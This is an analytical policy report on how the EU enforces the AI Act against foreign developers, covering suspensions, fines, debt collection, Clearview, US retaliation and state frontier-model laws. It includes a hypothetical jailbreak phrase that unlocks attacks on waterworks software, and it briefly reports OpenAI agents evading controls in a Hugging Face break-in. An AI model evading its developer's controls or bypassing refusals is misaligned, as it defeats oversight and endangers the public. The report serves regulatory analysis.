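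South Korea got the most cooperation from DeepSeek, which had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The authority found that the app had sent users' data, including what they typed, abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and changed some of its practices. During the ten-week suspension, existing users could keep the app and anyone could use the website. Use had fallen from its January peak before the suspension began, so any later fall does not show that the suspension worked.

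The Berlin authority asked DeepSeek in May to stop sending data to China or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, the authority used a notice procedure under the Digital Services Act, which requires app stores to examine a complaint but not to agree with it. An order would have put more pressure on the app stores.

None of these measures affected DeepSeek's open weights. In early 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were already offering the company's R1 model on their own cloud services, which did not send users' data to DeepSeek. Moving to such a host can solve a problem with data handling, but a fault in the model itself would remain.

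### China's rule on foreign services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, allow authorities to act against a foreign service without the developer's cooperation. Under Article 20, if a generative AI service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the national internet regulator notifies the relevant agencies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". These can include blocking the service at the network level, for which China already has an extensive filtering system. The article gives the foreign company no time to correct the fault and does not treat blocking as a last resort.

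China's network blocking is faster than the EU procedure and works against a company that never responds. It would be difficult to copy in the EU, where an authority has to justify each restriction and a company can challenge it in court. The effect of China's rule is hard to measure because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Blocking also does not stop open-weight models. Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, but developers there still download its models from mirror sites.

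### What a withdrawal costs

Withdrawing a model can hurt the businesses that build on it more than it hurts the developer. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the cloud company Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to many models, had to suspend it for everyone. Vercel did not know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, so customers went without it for 19 days.

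Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies often embed a model in internal tools and agents, which stop working when the model does. Cornelißen advises developers to build their software so they can change models through a setting, and to test a second provider or a self-hosted model in advance. A recruitment company that had done this could switch in a day, but would still have to check the new model for bias. An authority can reduce the harm by giving notice, but a long notice period leaves a dangerous product in use.

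Users also look for ways around a block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries during the 2023 suspension of ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT. The study measured how much code people produced, not its quality. Few companies depended on AI at the time, so a long suspension would probably be more disruptive today.

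Developers may also decide not to launch a product in Europe. Apple has withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU, though not from Macs, since announcing it in June 2026 (MacTechNews, *Petition für Siri AI & Apple Intelligence in der EU*). A petition to change this gathered roughly 10,000 signatures in about a week.

Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, for the absence of Siri AI from German iPhones. The Commission rejected that explanation in June, according to Marlene (*EU-Sprecher*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing in September over access for competing assistants (Retail-News, *Warum Siri AI auf deutschen iPhones vorerst gesperrt bleibt*, 2026). The case shows that a large company is willing to hold back a major product, but it is not evidence that the AI Act leads companies to do so.

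### One faulty model, offered in two forms

Suppose in 2027 a laboratory in China offers Europeans a model with systemic risk through an API and a phone app, and also publishes the weights. Someone discovers a short phrase that switches off the model's refusals, and the model then writes working attacks on the software that controls waterworks. The AI Office evaluates the model with 200 test requests, and 150 of them produce a usable attack. The laboratory does not reply to an invitation to talk.

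For the hosted service, the Commission should first request a mitigation measure under Article 93. The laboratory would have two weeks to add a filter on its servers that blocks such attacks in every version it offers. If it misses the deadline, the Commission should request that it disable the model's coding functions for EU customers and, if that fails, the whole service. Starting with a filter lets companies keep using the model for translation or customer service.

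The AI Office should check the result through ordinary accounts in several countries, using the API, the app and any cloud company that resells the model. It needs to try new wordings, because a filter might catch only the original phrase, and to make far more than 200 attempts. If all 200 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 200 times would have roughly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

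The phone app depends on the same servers, so the filter or restriction would cover it too. If the laboratory refuses to act, the AI Office might want Apple and Google to remove the app, but its legal basis for ordering this is uncertain. The app is an AI system, and a general chatbot that helps with hacking may not break any of the Act's rules for systems. Product law also allows measures against products that endanger their users, but here the victims would be the waterworks' customers. The AI Office may therefore have to ask the app stores to remove the app voluntarily.

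The Commission should request that the laboratory delete the faulty open-weight files, publish a corrected version and explain the risk. It should also ask repositories and European cloud hosts to remove or replace their copies, although Article 93 does not let it compel them. These steps protect companies that want a safe model, but an attacker who kept the old files can still use them. Even the corrected version offers limited protection, because people who have the weights can often train its refusals away.

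A drop in downloads from the laboratory's page would therefore prove little. The AI Office could learn more by searching repositories for copies of the faulty files and testing the versions that European hosts run. It should also alert the waterworks and the maker of the control software, since fixing the flaws in their systems would stop these attacks whichever copy of the model an attacker used.

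If the Commission shuts down the hosted service, some customers will install the downloaded model instead, without the laboratory's filter or monitoring. A filtered service may therefore be safer than a complete ban, provided the laboratory keeps the filter working. If the laboratory will not do so, the Commission should still restrict the service, because many people who can type a phrase into an app cannot run a frontier model on their own machines.

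## Fining a foreign company and collecting the money

An authority can fine a company in California by adopting a decision in Brussels or Madrid. It will be paid only if the company has money or property that a European bailiff can seize, or would rather pay than risk its European business. The AI Act sets out the fines in detail but leaves collection almost entirely to other law. Data-protection authorities already have this problem with the American face-search company Clearview AI, which they have fined about €100 million, apparently without collecting anything.

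### The maximum fines

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101, but only for an intentional or negligent breach. *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine, which applies to misleading answers as well as unsafe models. Article 99 sets three maximums for AI systems, depending on the breach. The table applies these maximums to a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and one with €100 million.

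| Breach | Maximum (whichever is higher) | €40 billion company | €100 million company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach by a model provider (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Prohibited AI practice | 7% or €35 million | €2.8 billion | €35 million |
| Most other breaches involving AI systems | 3% or €15 million | €1.2 billion | €15 million, or €3 million if a small mid-cap |
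| False or incomplete information about a system | 1% or €7.5 million | €400 million | €7.5 million, or €1 million if a small mid-cap |

A "small mid-cap" is a company just above the size of a small or medium-sized business. A firm with €100 million in turnover generally qualifies if it has fewer than 750 staff. In Osborne Clarke's text, the lower of the two amounts applies to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Small and medium-sized businesses get the lower amount for those too. Article 101 has no such reduction, so a start-up with €5 million in turnover could in theory be fined three times its turnover for a breach involving its model.

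These are upper limits. When setting a fine, an authority must consider how serious the breach was, among other things. For AI systems, it also considers whether the company reported the problem itself and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same breach.

The percentage caps are based on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a laboratory's turnover rose from €4 billion to €40 billion in a year, the maximum fine at 3% would be €120 million, or 0.3% of its current turnover.

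### Daily payments

Unlike a fine, which punishes a company for what it has done, a daily payment pressures a company that is still refusing to obey. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can charge a company it supervises for each day that it ignores a binding information request, refuses an inspection, breaks a binding commitment or fails to correct its system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* awkwardly words the daily limit as "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover".

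The sensible reading is that the daily limit is 5% of average daily turnover. The larger company takes in about €110 million a day, so it would pay up to about €5.5 million a day. At that rate, its payments would equal the €1.2 billion maximum fine after 219 days. The smaller company would pay up to about €13,700 a day. On another reading, the AI Office could charge 5% of *annual* turnover every day. The larger company would then pay €2 billion a day and owe a full year's turnover after 20 days. A court would be very unlikely to accept that reading, because the payments must be proportionate.

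Model providers probably do not face daily payments. Article 101 lists factors for the European Commission to consider when it sets "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Commission's procedural regulation has time limits for both. But neither text, nor Articles 88 to 94, gives the Commission the power to impose daily payments on model providers. The Commission could argue that lawmakers must have mentioned such payments for a reason. A developer could answer that a penalty needs a clear legal basis, and that lawmakers provide one when they want to, as in Article 75c.

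A laboratory that withholds its chatbot's logs after a binding request can face a penalty that grows every day. If it withholds its model's weights, the Commission can fine it, but would probably have to make a new request and prove a new refusal before fining it again.

### From a decision to a debt

Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A court case does not automatically suspend payment, but the Commission generally accepts a bank guarantee instead until the case ends. This can take more than a decade. Intel paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009 and got the money back after an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

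The Commission has an advantage over national authorities in collecting fines. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its decisions to fine companies are enforceable in every member state through the ordinary procedure for civil debts. The member state checks only that the decision is authentic. The Commission has five years to enforce a final fine against a model provider, and each attempt to collect restarts the period.

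A Spanish authority that fines a foreign company can collect the money from the company's property in Spain. If the company's only European bank account is in Germany, the authority needs German help. The EU's main rules on cross-border judgments exclude administrative matters, and the EU's scheme for recognising financial penalties may not cover the fine.

### What a bailiff can seize

Suppose the Commission fines the American laboratory, which has a subsidiary in Dublin. If the decision names only the American company, a bailiff can seize what that company itself owns in the EU, which might include a bank account, European trademarks or its shares in the Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary's bank account belongs to a separate company, so the Commission would do better to name both companies if it can show that both are responsible.

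The authority can also collect money that customers owe the laboratory. If a Spanish employer owes €50,000 for a year's access, a court can order the employer to pay the authority instead. This works for businesses that pay by invoice, but hardly at all for consumers who pay in advance by card, because their money has usually left Europe before anyone can stop it. An app store that collects subscriptions and passes the money on later may hold a larger sum.

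EU competition law often makes a parent company liable for its subsidiary. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns, and may fine both. Article 99 borrows the competition-law term "undertaking", so the turnover of the whole group probably counts. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, though the Commission would surely argue that this includes the group's. If the provider were a subsidiary with €100 million in turnover and its group had €40 billion, the maximum fine could be €15 million or €1.2 billion, depending on whether the court agreed.

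The developer's representative in the EU is a poor substitute, since the Act does not make it pay its client's fines.

### Why foreign courts will not collect

If the Commission sued in California to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, the court would almost certainly refuse to help, because courts do not normally enforce another state's penalties. They regard punishment as an exercise of a state's own power, which stops at its border.

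The leading authority in both the United States and England comes from a dispute over a New York law that made directors liable for a company's debts if they misstated its capital. A creditor named Huntington won a judgment under the law against a director, Attrill, and tried to enforce it in Maryland and Ontario. In *Huntington v Attrill*, the US Supreme Court (1892) and the Privy Council in London (1893), then Canada's final court of appeal, both asked whether the law punished an offence against the public or compensated a private person. The money went to a creditor, so the judgment was not a penalty and Huntington could enforce it.

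An AI Act fine fails this test because it punishes a breach of public law and the money goes to a public budget. California's statute on foreign money judgments also expressly excludes fines and other penalties. English courts look at the purpose of a claim as well as its form. In *United States v Inkley* (1988), the American government had obtained a civil judgment in Florida against a man who had left the country while on bail. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because its purpose was to support a criminal prosecution.

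Daily penalties would probably be no easier to collect. In 2000, a Paris court threatened Yahoo with a penalty of 100,000 francs a day unless it stopped French users from reaching sales of Nazi memorabilia. When a US appeals court ruled on the dispute in 2006, judges wrote in the leading opinion that an American court was very unlikely to enforce such a penalty.

The same test is more favourable to victims. If rejected job applicants won damages in Spain against a foreign software company, an American court might enforce the award because it would be compensation. Article 110 of the AI Act also brings the Act under the EU's directive on collective actions, which lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of people. However, job applicants may not count as consumers, and an American court could still refuse enforcement on other grounds, such as the Spanish court's lack of jurisdiction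 over the company.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from the internet and lets customers, mainly police forces, search them. In May 2021, privacy groups complained about it to authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom, as Fortune (2021) reported. The company said it did not operate in the EU. Because it had no office there, each country could fine it over its own residents' data, as heise online's *Clearview* explains.

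| Authority | Date of decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview AI come to €95.7 million. According to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*, Clearview has paid none of the fines and contested only the British one. Austria's authority also found Clearview's activities illegal but did not fine it.

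A daily penalty increased Clearview's debt to France, but the company still did not pay. France had threatened to charge it €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, and the second French fine covered the equivalent of 52 days.

The Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview AI in September 2024. It also ordered the company to end the violations, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview had not objected in time, so it could no longer appeal. Its chief legal officer nevertheless called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). He was probably right that it is unenforceable, at least while the company keeps its money in the United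 States.

American courts can reach Clearview, but even in the United States its opponents have had trouble getting money from it. To settle privacy claims by Americans, the company offered a 23% stake in itself instead of cash. The parties valued the stake at about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million. A federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The European fines amount to roughly half the company's implied value, so Clearview might not have been able to pay them all even if it had wanted to.

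### The British case on jurisdiction

Clearview has no office in the United Kingdom and no British police force among its clients, the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. The company argued that the Information Commissioner had no power over it, and in October 2023 a first tribunal agreed. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025), the tribunal considered Clearview's activities to be within the law's territorial scope but outside the subjects it covers, because the company's clients were foreign police and security bodies.

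The Upper Tribunal largely reversed this on 6 October 2025, accepting three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal. It gave Clearview permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges have to decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes it outside British data-protection law. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

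Clearview may care more about the accompanying order to delete British residents' data than about the fine. It argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company would presumably struggle to tell which of its billions of photographs show people who live in Britain.

More than four years after the fine, the courts have dealt only with jurisdiction, which the first tribunal took as a preliminary point. If the Commissioner wins on that, Clearview can still dispute the breach and the amount. Even if the fine is upheld, Clearview has no assets in Britain to seize.

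### Pursuing the directors

Authorities that cannot collect a fine from a company may try to penalize the people who run it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. It reasoned that directors are liable if they know of a violation and have the power to stop it but let it continue. No penalty against a director seems to have followed.

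In October 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties, and Austria punishes certain data-protection offences with up to a year in prison. noyb says that criminal procedure allows action across the EU and that executives would be at risk "in particular if traveling to Europe".

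The complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and no charges seem to have followed. The United States would probably not extradite anyone, because its treaties generally require an offence punishable by more than a year in prison. Still, an executive who wants to travel to Europe may take the threat of arrest more seriously than another unpaid fine.

Under the AI Act, member states could try something similar for AI systems, but probably not for breaches of the rules on models.

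### Italy's fine on OpenAI

OpenAI responded very differently to a European fine. In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority ended the investigation that had begun with its suspension of ChatGPT and fined the company €15 million. The authority repeated its main objections from 2023 and said OpenAI had also failed to report a data breach to it. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

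OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period in question. It challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

Neither company's fine has brought in any lasting revenue, for different reasons. Clearview could ignore final decisions because it had little to lose in Europe. OpenAI had millions of European users and a subsidiary in Dublin, so it had to fight the fine in court. An authority that fines a company like OpenAI mainly risks losing in court, so it needs good evidence and lawyers more than it needs ways to force payment.

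### Which developers a fine can move

Fines work best against developers with European subsidiaries and large European sales. If the €40 billion company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, the maximum fine of €1.2 billion equals about 55 days of its European sales. It would probably contest the fine and pay if it lost. But it might treat a much smaller fine as a cost of doing business, particularly if delaying a safety measure had helped it launch a model before a competitor.

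The €100 million company might instead leave Europe and never pay if only 5% of its turnover comes from there, because the maximum fine for a model provider would equal three years of its European sales.

Many lawyers and officials therefore expect the threat of losing the market to persuade developers when fines cannot. There is some evidence for this. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU, two months before the Commission could fine model providers. But the EU had been asking for months, and Anthropic knew that the power to fine was coming, so it is unclear whether the company acted to keep its access to the market or to avoid a fine.

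The threat of exclusion is most useful against a company that sells in Europe but keeps its money elsewhere. Suppose the Canadian recruitment company has hundreds of customers in Spain, who all pay by card into an account in Toronto. The company might never pay a Spanish fine, but it would lose its Spanish sales once customers obeyed a ban on the tool. The authority can enforce that ban because the customers are in Spain.

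In urgent cases involving models, the Commission's procedural regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight. A developer could object that the AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for fines, not to give itself a new power to block models.

Exclusion cannot fully replace fines, however, because the AI Act does not make payment a condition of staying on the market. If a laboratory misled the AI Office, then corrected its answers but refused to pay the fine, the Commission would have little reason to withdraw a model that now complied. It would have to collect the fine from the laboratory's European income. A fine is also more suitable than exclusion for a breach that has ended, such as reporting an incident months late.

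Neither tool does much against a developer without European sales or assets. Clearview harmed Europeans by collecting their photographs, which it could do without European customers. The AI Act now prohibits selling or using systems that build face databases by indiscriminate scraping, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. But the ban might not cover a company whose customers are all outside the EU, unless somebody uses the search results in the EU.

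A laboratory in China that gives away its model's weights and sells nothing in Europe has no income there to seize and no sales to lose. An unpaid fine could still matter later if the laboratory wanted to open a European office or sell itself to a company that has one.

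## When the developer's home government objects or helps

When the EU fines an American technology company, it may have to deal with the US government as well as the company. Since December 2025, the US government has responded to European digital rules with visa bans, tariff threats and support for a company's court case. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, and state officials can enforce them much closer to the developers' staff and money.

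### The American case and the European reply

US officials object to Europe's digital rules on grounds of sovereignty, free speech, fairness and innovation. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department accused the European Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on the social network X an attack on the American people and said "the days of censoring Americans online are over", according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. President Trump, quoted by ITIF (2026), said that digital taxes and market rules discriminate against American technology and "give a complete pass" to China's largest companies. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could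 kill a transformative industry.

The EU replies that anyone who sells in its market must follow its law. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it the EU's "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. "If you comply with our rules, you don't get a fine," said Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, quoted by DW. The United States follows the same principle, and American authorities penalised Volkswagen over its diesel cars.

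The sovereignty argument is weak in X's case, since the company has a subsidiary in Dublin and millions of European users. It is stronger for a small website with no staff or property outside the United States. The speech argument applies better to rules on online content than to a duty to protect a model's weights from theft. As for discrimination, Chinese companies are not exempt, since Ireland's data-protection authority fined the Chinese-owned app TikTok €530 million in 2025. American companies still pay most of the large fines, but they also run most of the largest platforms, so the totals cannot show bias. The innovation argument is about whether the rules are wise, not whether the EU may make them.

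### The fine on X and what followed

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it did not give researchers proper access to public data. Fixing these breaches would not require X to remove any posts, so the fine is a poor example of censorship.

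| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Vance criticises the expected fine before the Commission announces it |
| 5 December | The Commission fines X; senior US officials denounce the decision |
| Mid-December | The US Trade Representative threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies |
| 23 December | The State Department announces visa bans on five Europeans |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's plan to correct two of the breaches |
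| 24 September | The Justice Department says it has applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court |
| Mid-January 2027 | X's six months to carry out the plan run out |

On the day of the fine, some officials were already suggesting a US response, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Locks Arms With Musk's X Against EU Tech Enforcement*. X's first response was mostly symbolic. It closed the Commission's advertising account, but the Commission had stopped paying for advertisements on X two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

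The trade threat was more concrete. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the US Trade Representative's office named possible targets, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French AI developer Mistral AI. A dispute about American platforms could therefore hurt a European AI developer that had no part in it.

The visa bans covered Thierry Breton, who had championed the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had left the Commission in 2024 and the others had never worked on its cases, so the bans could not stop an investigation. But officials now working on cases against American companies may wonder whether they will still be able to visit the United States afterwards.

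The Commission did not withdraw the fine, but its later decision to accept X's action plan looks lenient, because the Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026)). The Commission may have wanted to avoid another clash with Washington. It may also have preferred a flawed plan it could monitor to a further dispute about a better one. An independent auditor will check the measures, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), and the audit should help show whether the plan was too weak.

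The Justice Department's application to support X may not succeed. EU courts normally admit an outside government only if it has a direct interest in the result. In 2017, the General Court refused to let the United States support Apple in a case about Irish tax, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal a year later. Even if the court admits the United States, it will decide the case under EU law.

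### Tariffs and trade investigations

The US government's main means of pressure is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. On 21 July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation into the EU's platform and competition rules. Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced an investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

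His administration does not seem to have formally opened that investigation. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods on 25 November, but the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) based that proposal on excess manufacturing capacity. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, notes that 15% is also the ceiling the two sides agreed in July 2025. The hearing is planned for 25 January 2027. The EU could still face pressure over its digital rules in the talks, because a government can offer to lower a tariff in return for an unrelated concession.

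US officials already claim some success, though neither of the following examples concerns the AI Act. In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he had Section 301 actions in draft and wanted "outcomes" rather than tariffs for their own sake. The Korea Times (2026) reports that his example was France, which had held off on raising its digital services tax to 6%. The threat may have contributed, but French politicians could have had their own reasons. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) also quotes Greer as saying that the Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with Washington "really for the first time ever".

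### 4chan's lawsuit and the shield bills

The British case of 4chan, an American message board with no presence outside the United States, shows what happens when a company has nothing to lose abroad. The British regulator Ofcom decided that the Online Safety Act covered the site because it claimed more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 7% of them British, or roughly 1.4 million people. Ofcom asked for a written assessment of the risks from illegal content, and 4chan responded by citing the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

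4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign state bodies from such lawsuits. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Reason, *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court*, 2026). According to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom had already imposed £520,000 in penalties on 4chan that year.

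The judge also remarked that Ofcom might struggle to collect a fine through an American court, since those courts generally refuse foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties. The remark does not bind other judges, but 4chan's lawyer treats it as a victory in practice (Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). In October, Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines the regulator had imposed under the Act since March 2025. According to an account of the hearing reproduced in Tsai (2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*), four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors and three carried on unchanged.

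A site that blocks British visitors has mostly stopped exposing them to the risk, even if it never pays. Byrne himself says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused. The others have not necessarily complied. Large companies fight in British courts rather than refuse outright. Meta, X and TikTok did so over Ofcom's demands for data and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

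The dispute inspired several American bills to shield companies from foreign orders. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains that the federal GRANITE Act would forbid American courts to enforce any foreign fine, order or demand based on a "foreign censorship law". A company could sue the foreign regulator for a ruling that its demand is unenforceable, but could not win damages. Alexandersson's *GRANITE ACT* (2026) points out that the bill would probably not protect the European subsidiaries of American platforms. Byrne says that the GRANITE Act and a second bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom.

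Wyoming's House of Representatives passed a state version earlier in 2026, according to ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026). A legislative committee has since drafted a milder bill for 2027, which suggests that the first did not become law. The new draft, *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026), would leave foreign states' immunity intact and rule out damages. It would also bar state officials from helping foreign authorities obtain evidence when protected expression is a "substantial factor" in the case.

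These bills would make little difference to fines under the AI Act, which American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce anyway. The ban on helping with evidence could matter more if California adopted it, since many of the leading laboratories are there. The bills also may not cover a typical case against a model developer. A fine for failing to report a cyberattack has little to do with speech. A duty to label AI-generated images might count as forcing a company to speak, but American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

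### Whether the pressure has changed AI Act enforcement

No public document seems to show the Commission dropping or delaying an AI Act case because of American pressure. The closest evidence is a New York Times article from September 2026. According to Uuk's summary of it, the commissioners were undecided on whether to step up AI regulation because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm. This shows that they consider such harm when weighing future policy, but not that they have held back an existing case.

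Unfinished standards and fears about competitiveness contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules, which critics can also cite as a concession to Washington. The delay helps European companies as much as American ones. Postponing the rules for models would have been a better way to satisfy Washington, since they apply mainly to large foreign laboratories. The powers to enforce those rules took effect on schedule on 2 August, nine days after Trump's threat over the Google fine. The AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over the laboratories' own products.

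Within weeks, the Commission began questioning developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, despite American pressure. That pressure may still have influenced which questions the Commission asked or how long it waited for answers, but outsiders cannot see this. By early December, the Commission had not fined any model developer or announced a formal investigation. That proves little after four months, because the first fine under the Digital Services Act took two years.

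The Commission was reportedly considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, just before the tariff hearing. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", and the six months end on 2 February 2027. If, after two rounds of questions, the Commission postponed the investigations without giving a reason, the suspicion of political pressure would be more plausible.

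### Chinese developers

Little is public about the AI Office's dealings with Chinese developers. None of the large Chinese laboratories was on the list of Code of Practice signatories that the Commission first published in August 2025, and there is no public sign that one has joined since.

It is also hard to tell which Chinese laboratories have appointed representatives, because the Act does not require a public register of representatives for models. The Commission's template for the summary of training data has a field for the representative's name, so a published summary should include it. If a developer has not published a summary, outsiders have no easy way to check. Many Chinese laboratories release their models openly, so they may not need a representative.

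The unnamed Asian companies that received the August information requests may have included Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's dealings with authorities in South Korea and Italy suggest contact is possible.

The size of a company's European business probably affects how it responds to regulators more than its nationality does. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which also develops AI models, has a large subsidiary in Dublin and challenged its €530 million fine in the Irish courts, much as an American company would. A laboratory that only publishes model weights has far less reason to respond to European regulators.

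Beijing does not seem to have made the AI Act a trade dispute, as Washington has with Europe's platform rules, but it offers European authorities little help either. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require a laboratory in Hangzhou to make a model safe if it offers that model only to Europeans.

### California's and New York's laws

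California's frontier model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state office. The table compares them with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
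|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Size of company | Any | Fines and the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for further violations |
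| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

California's attorney general can sue a laboratory in San Francisco without any dispute about jurisdiction, and a California court can order it to pay. This avoids the problem that European authorities could not overcome in the Clearview case. But the fine may be too small to worry a large company. For a laboratory with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine is more than a thousand times California's $1 million.

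The California law goes further than the EU's in some ways. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, an area where the AI Act's reach is disputed. It also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an engineer at OpenAI had warned California's attorney general about poorly monitored tests, they could have relied on that protection. Sending the same warning to the EU's AI Office would be riskier, because the law does not list foreign regulators among the protected recipients.

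Even so, California might not have received a report of the Hugging Face break-in. Its law requires a report of a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in. The law also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents did evade controls, but the company could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk.

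This definition also leaves out most of what European authorities want to enforce. SB 53 would not cover the recruitment tool that rejected applicants with North African names, however many employers in Spain used it. The law also does not require developers to have a copyright policy or to give information to companies that build products on their models. California has a separate law on publishing information about training data.

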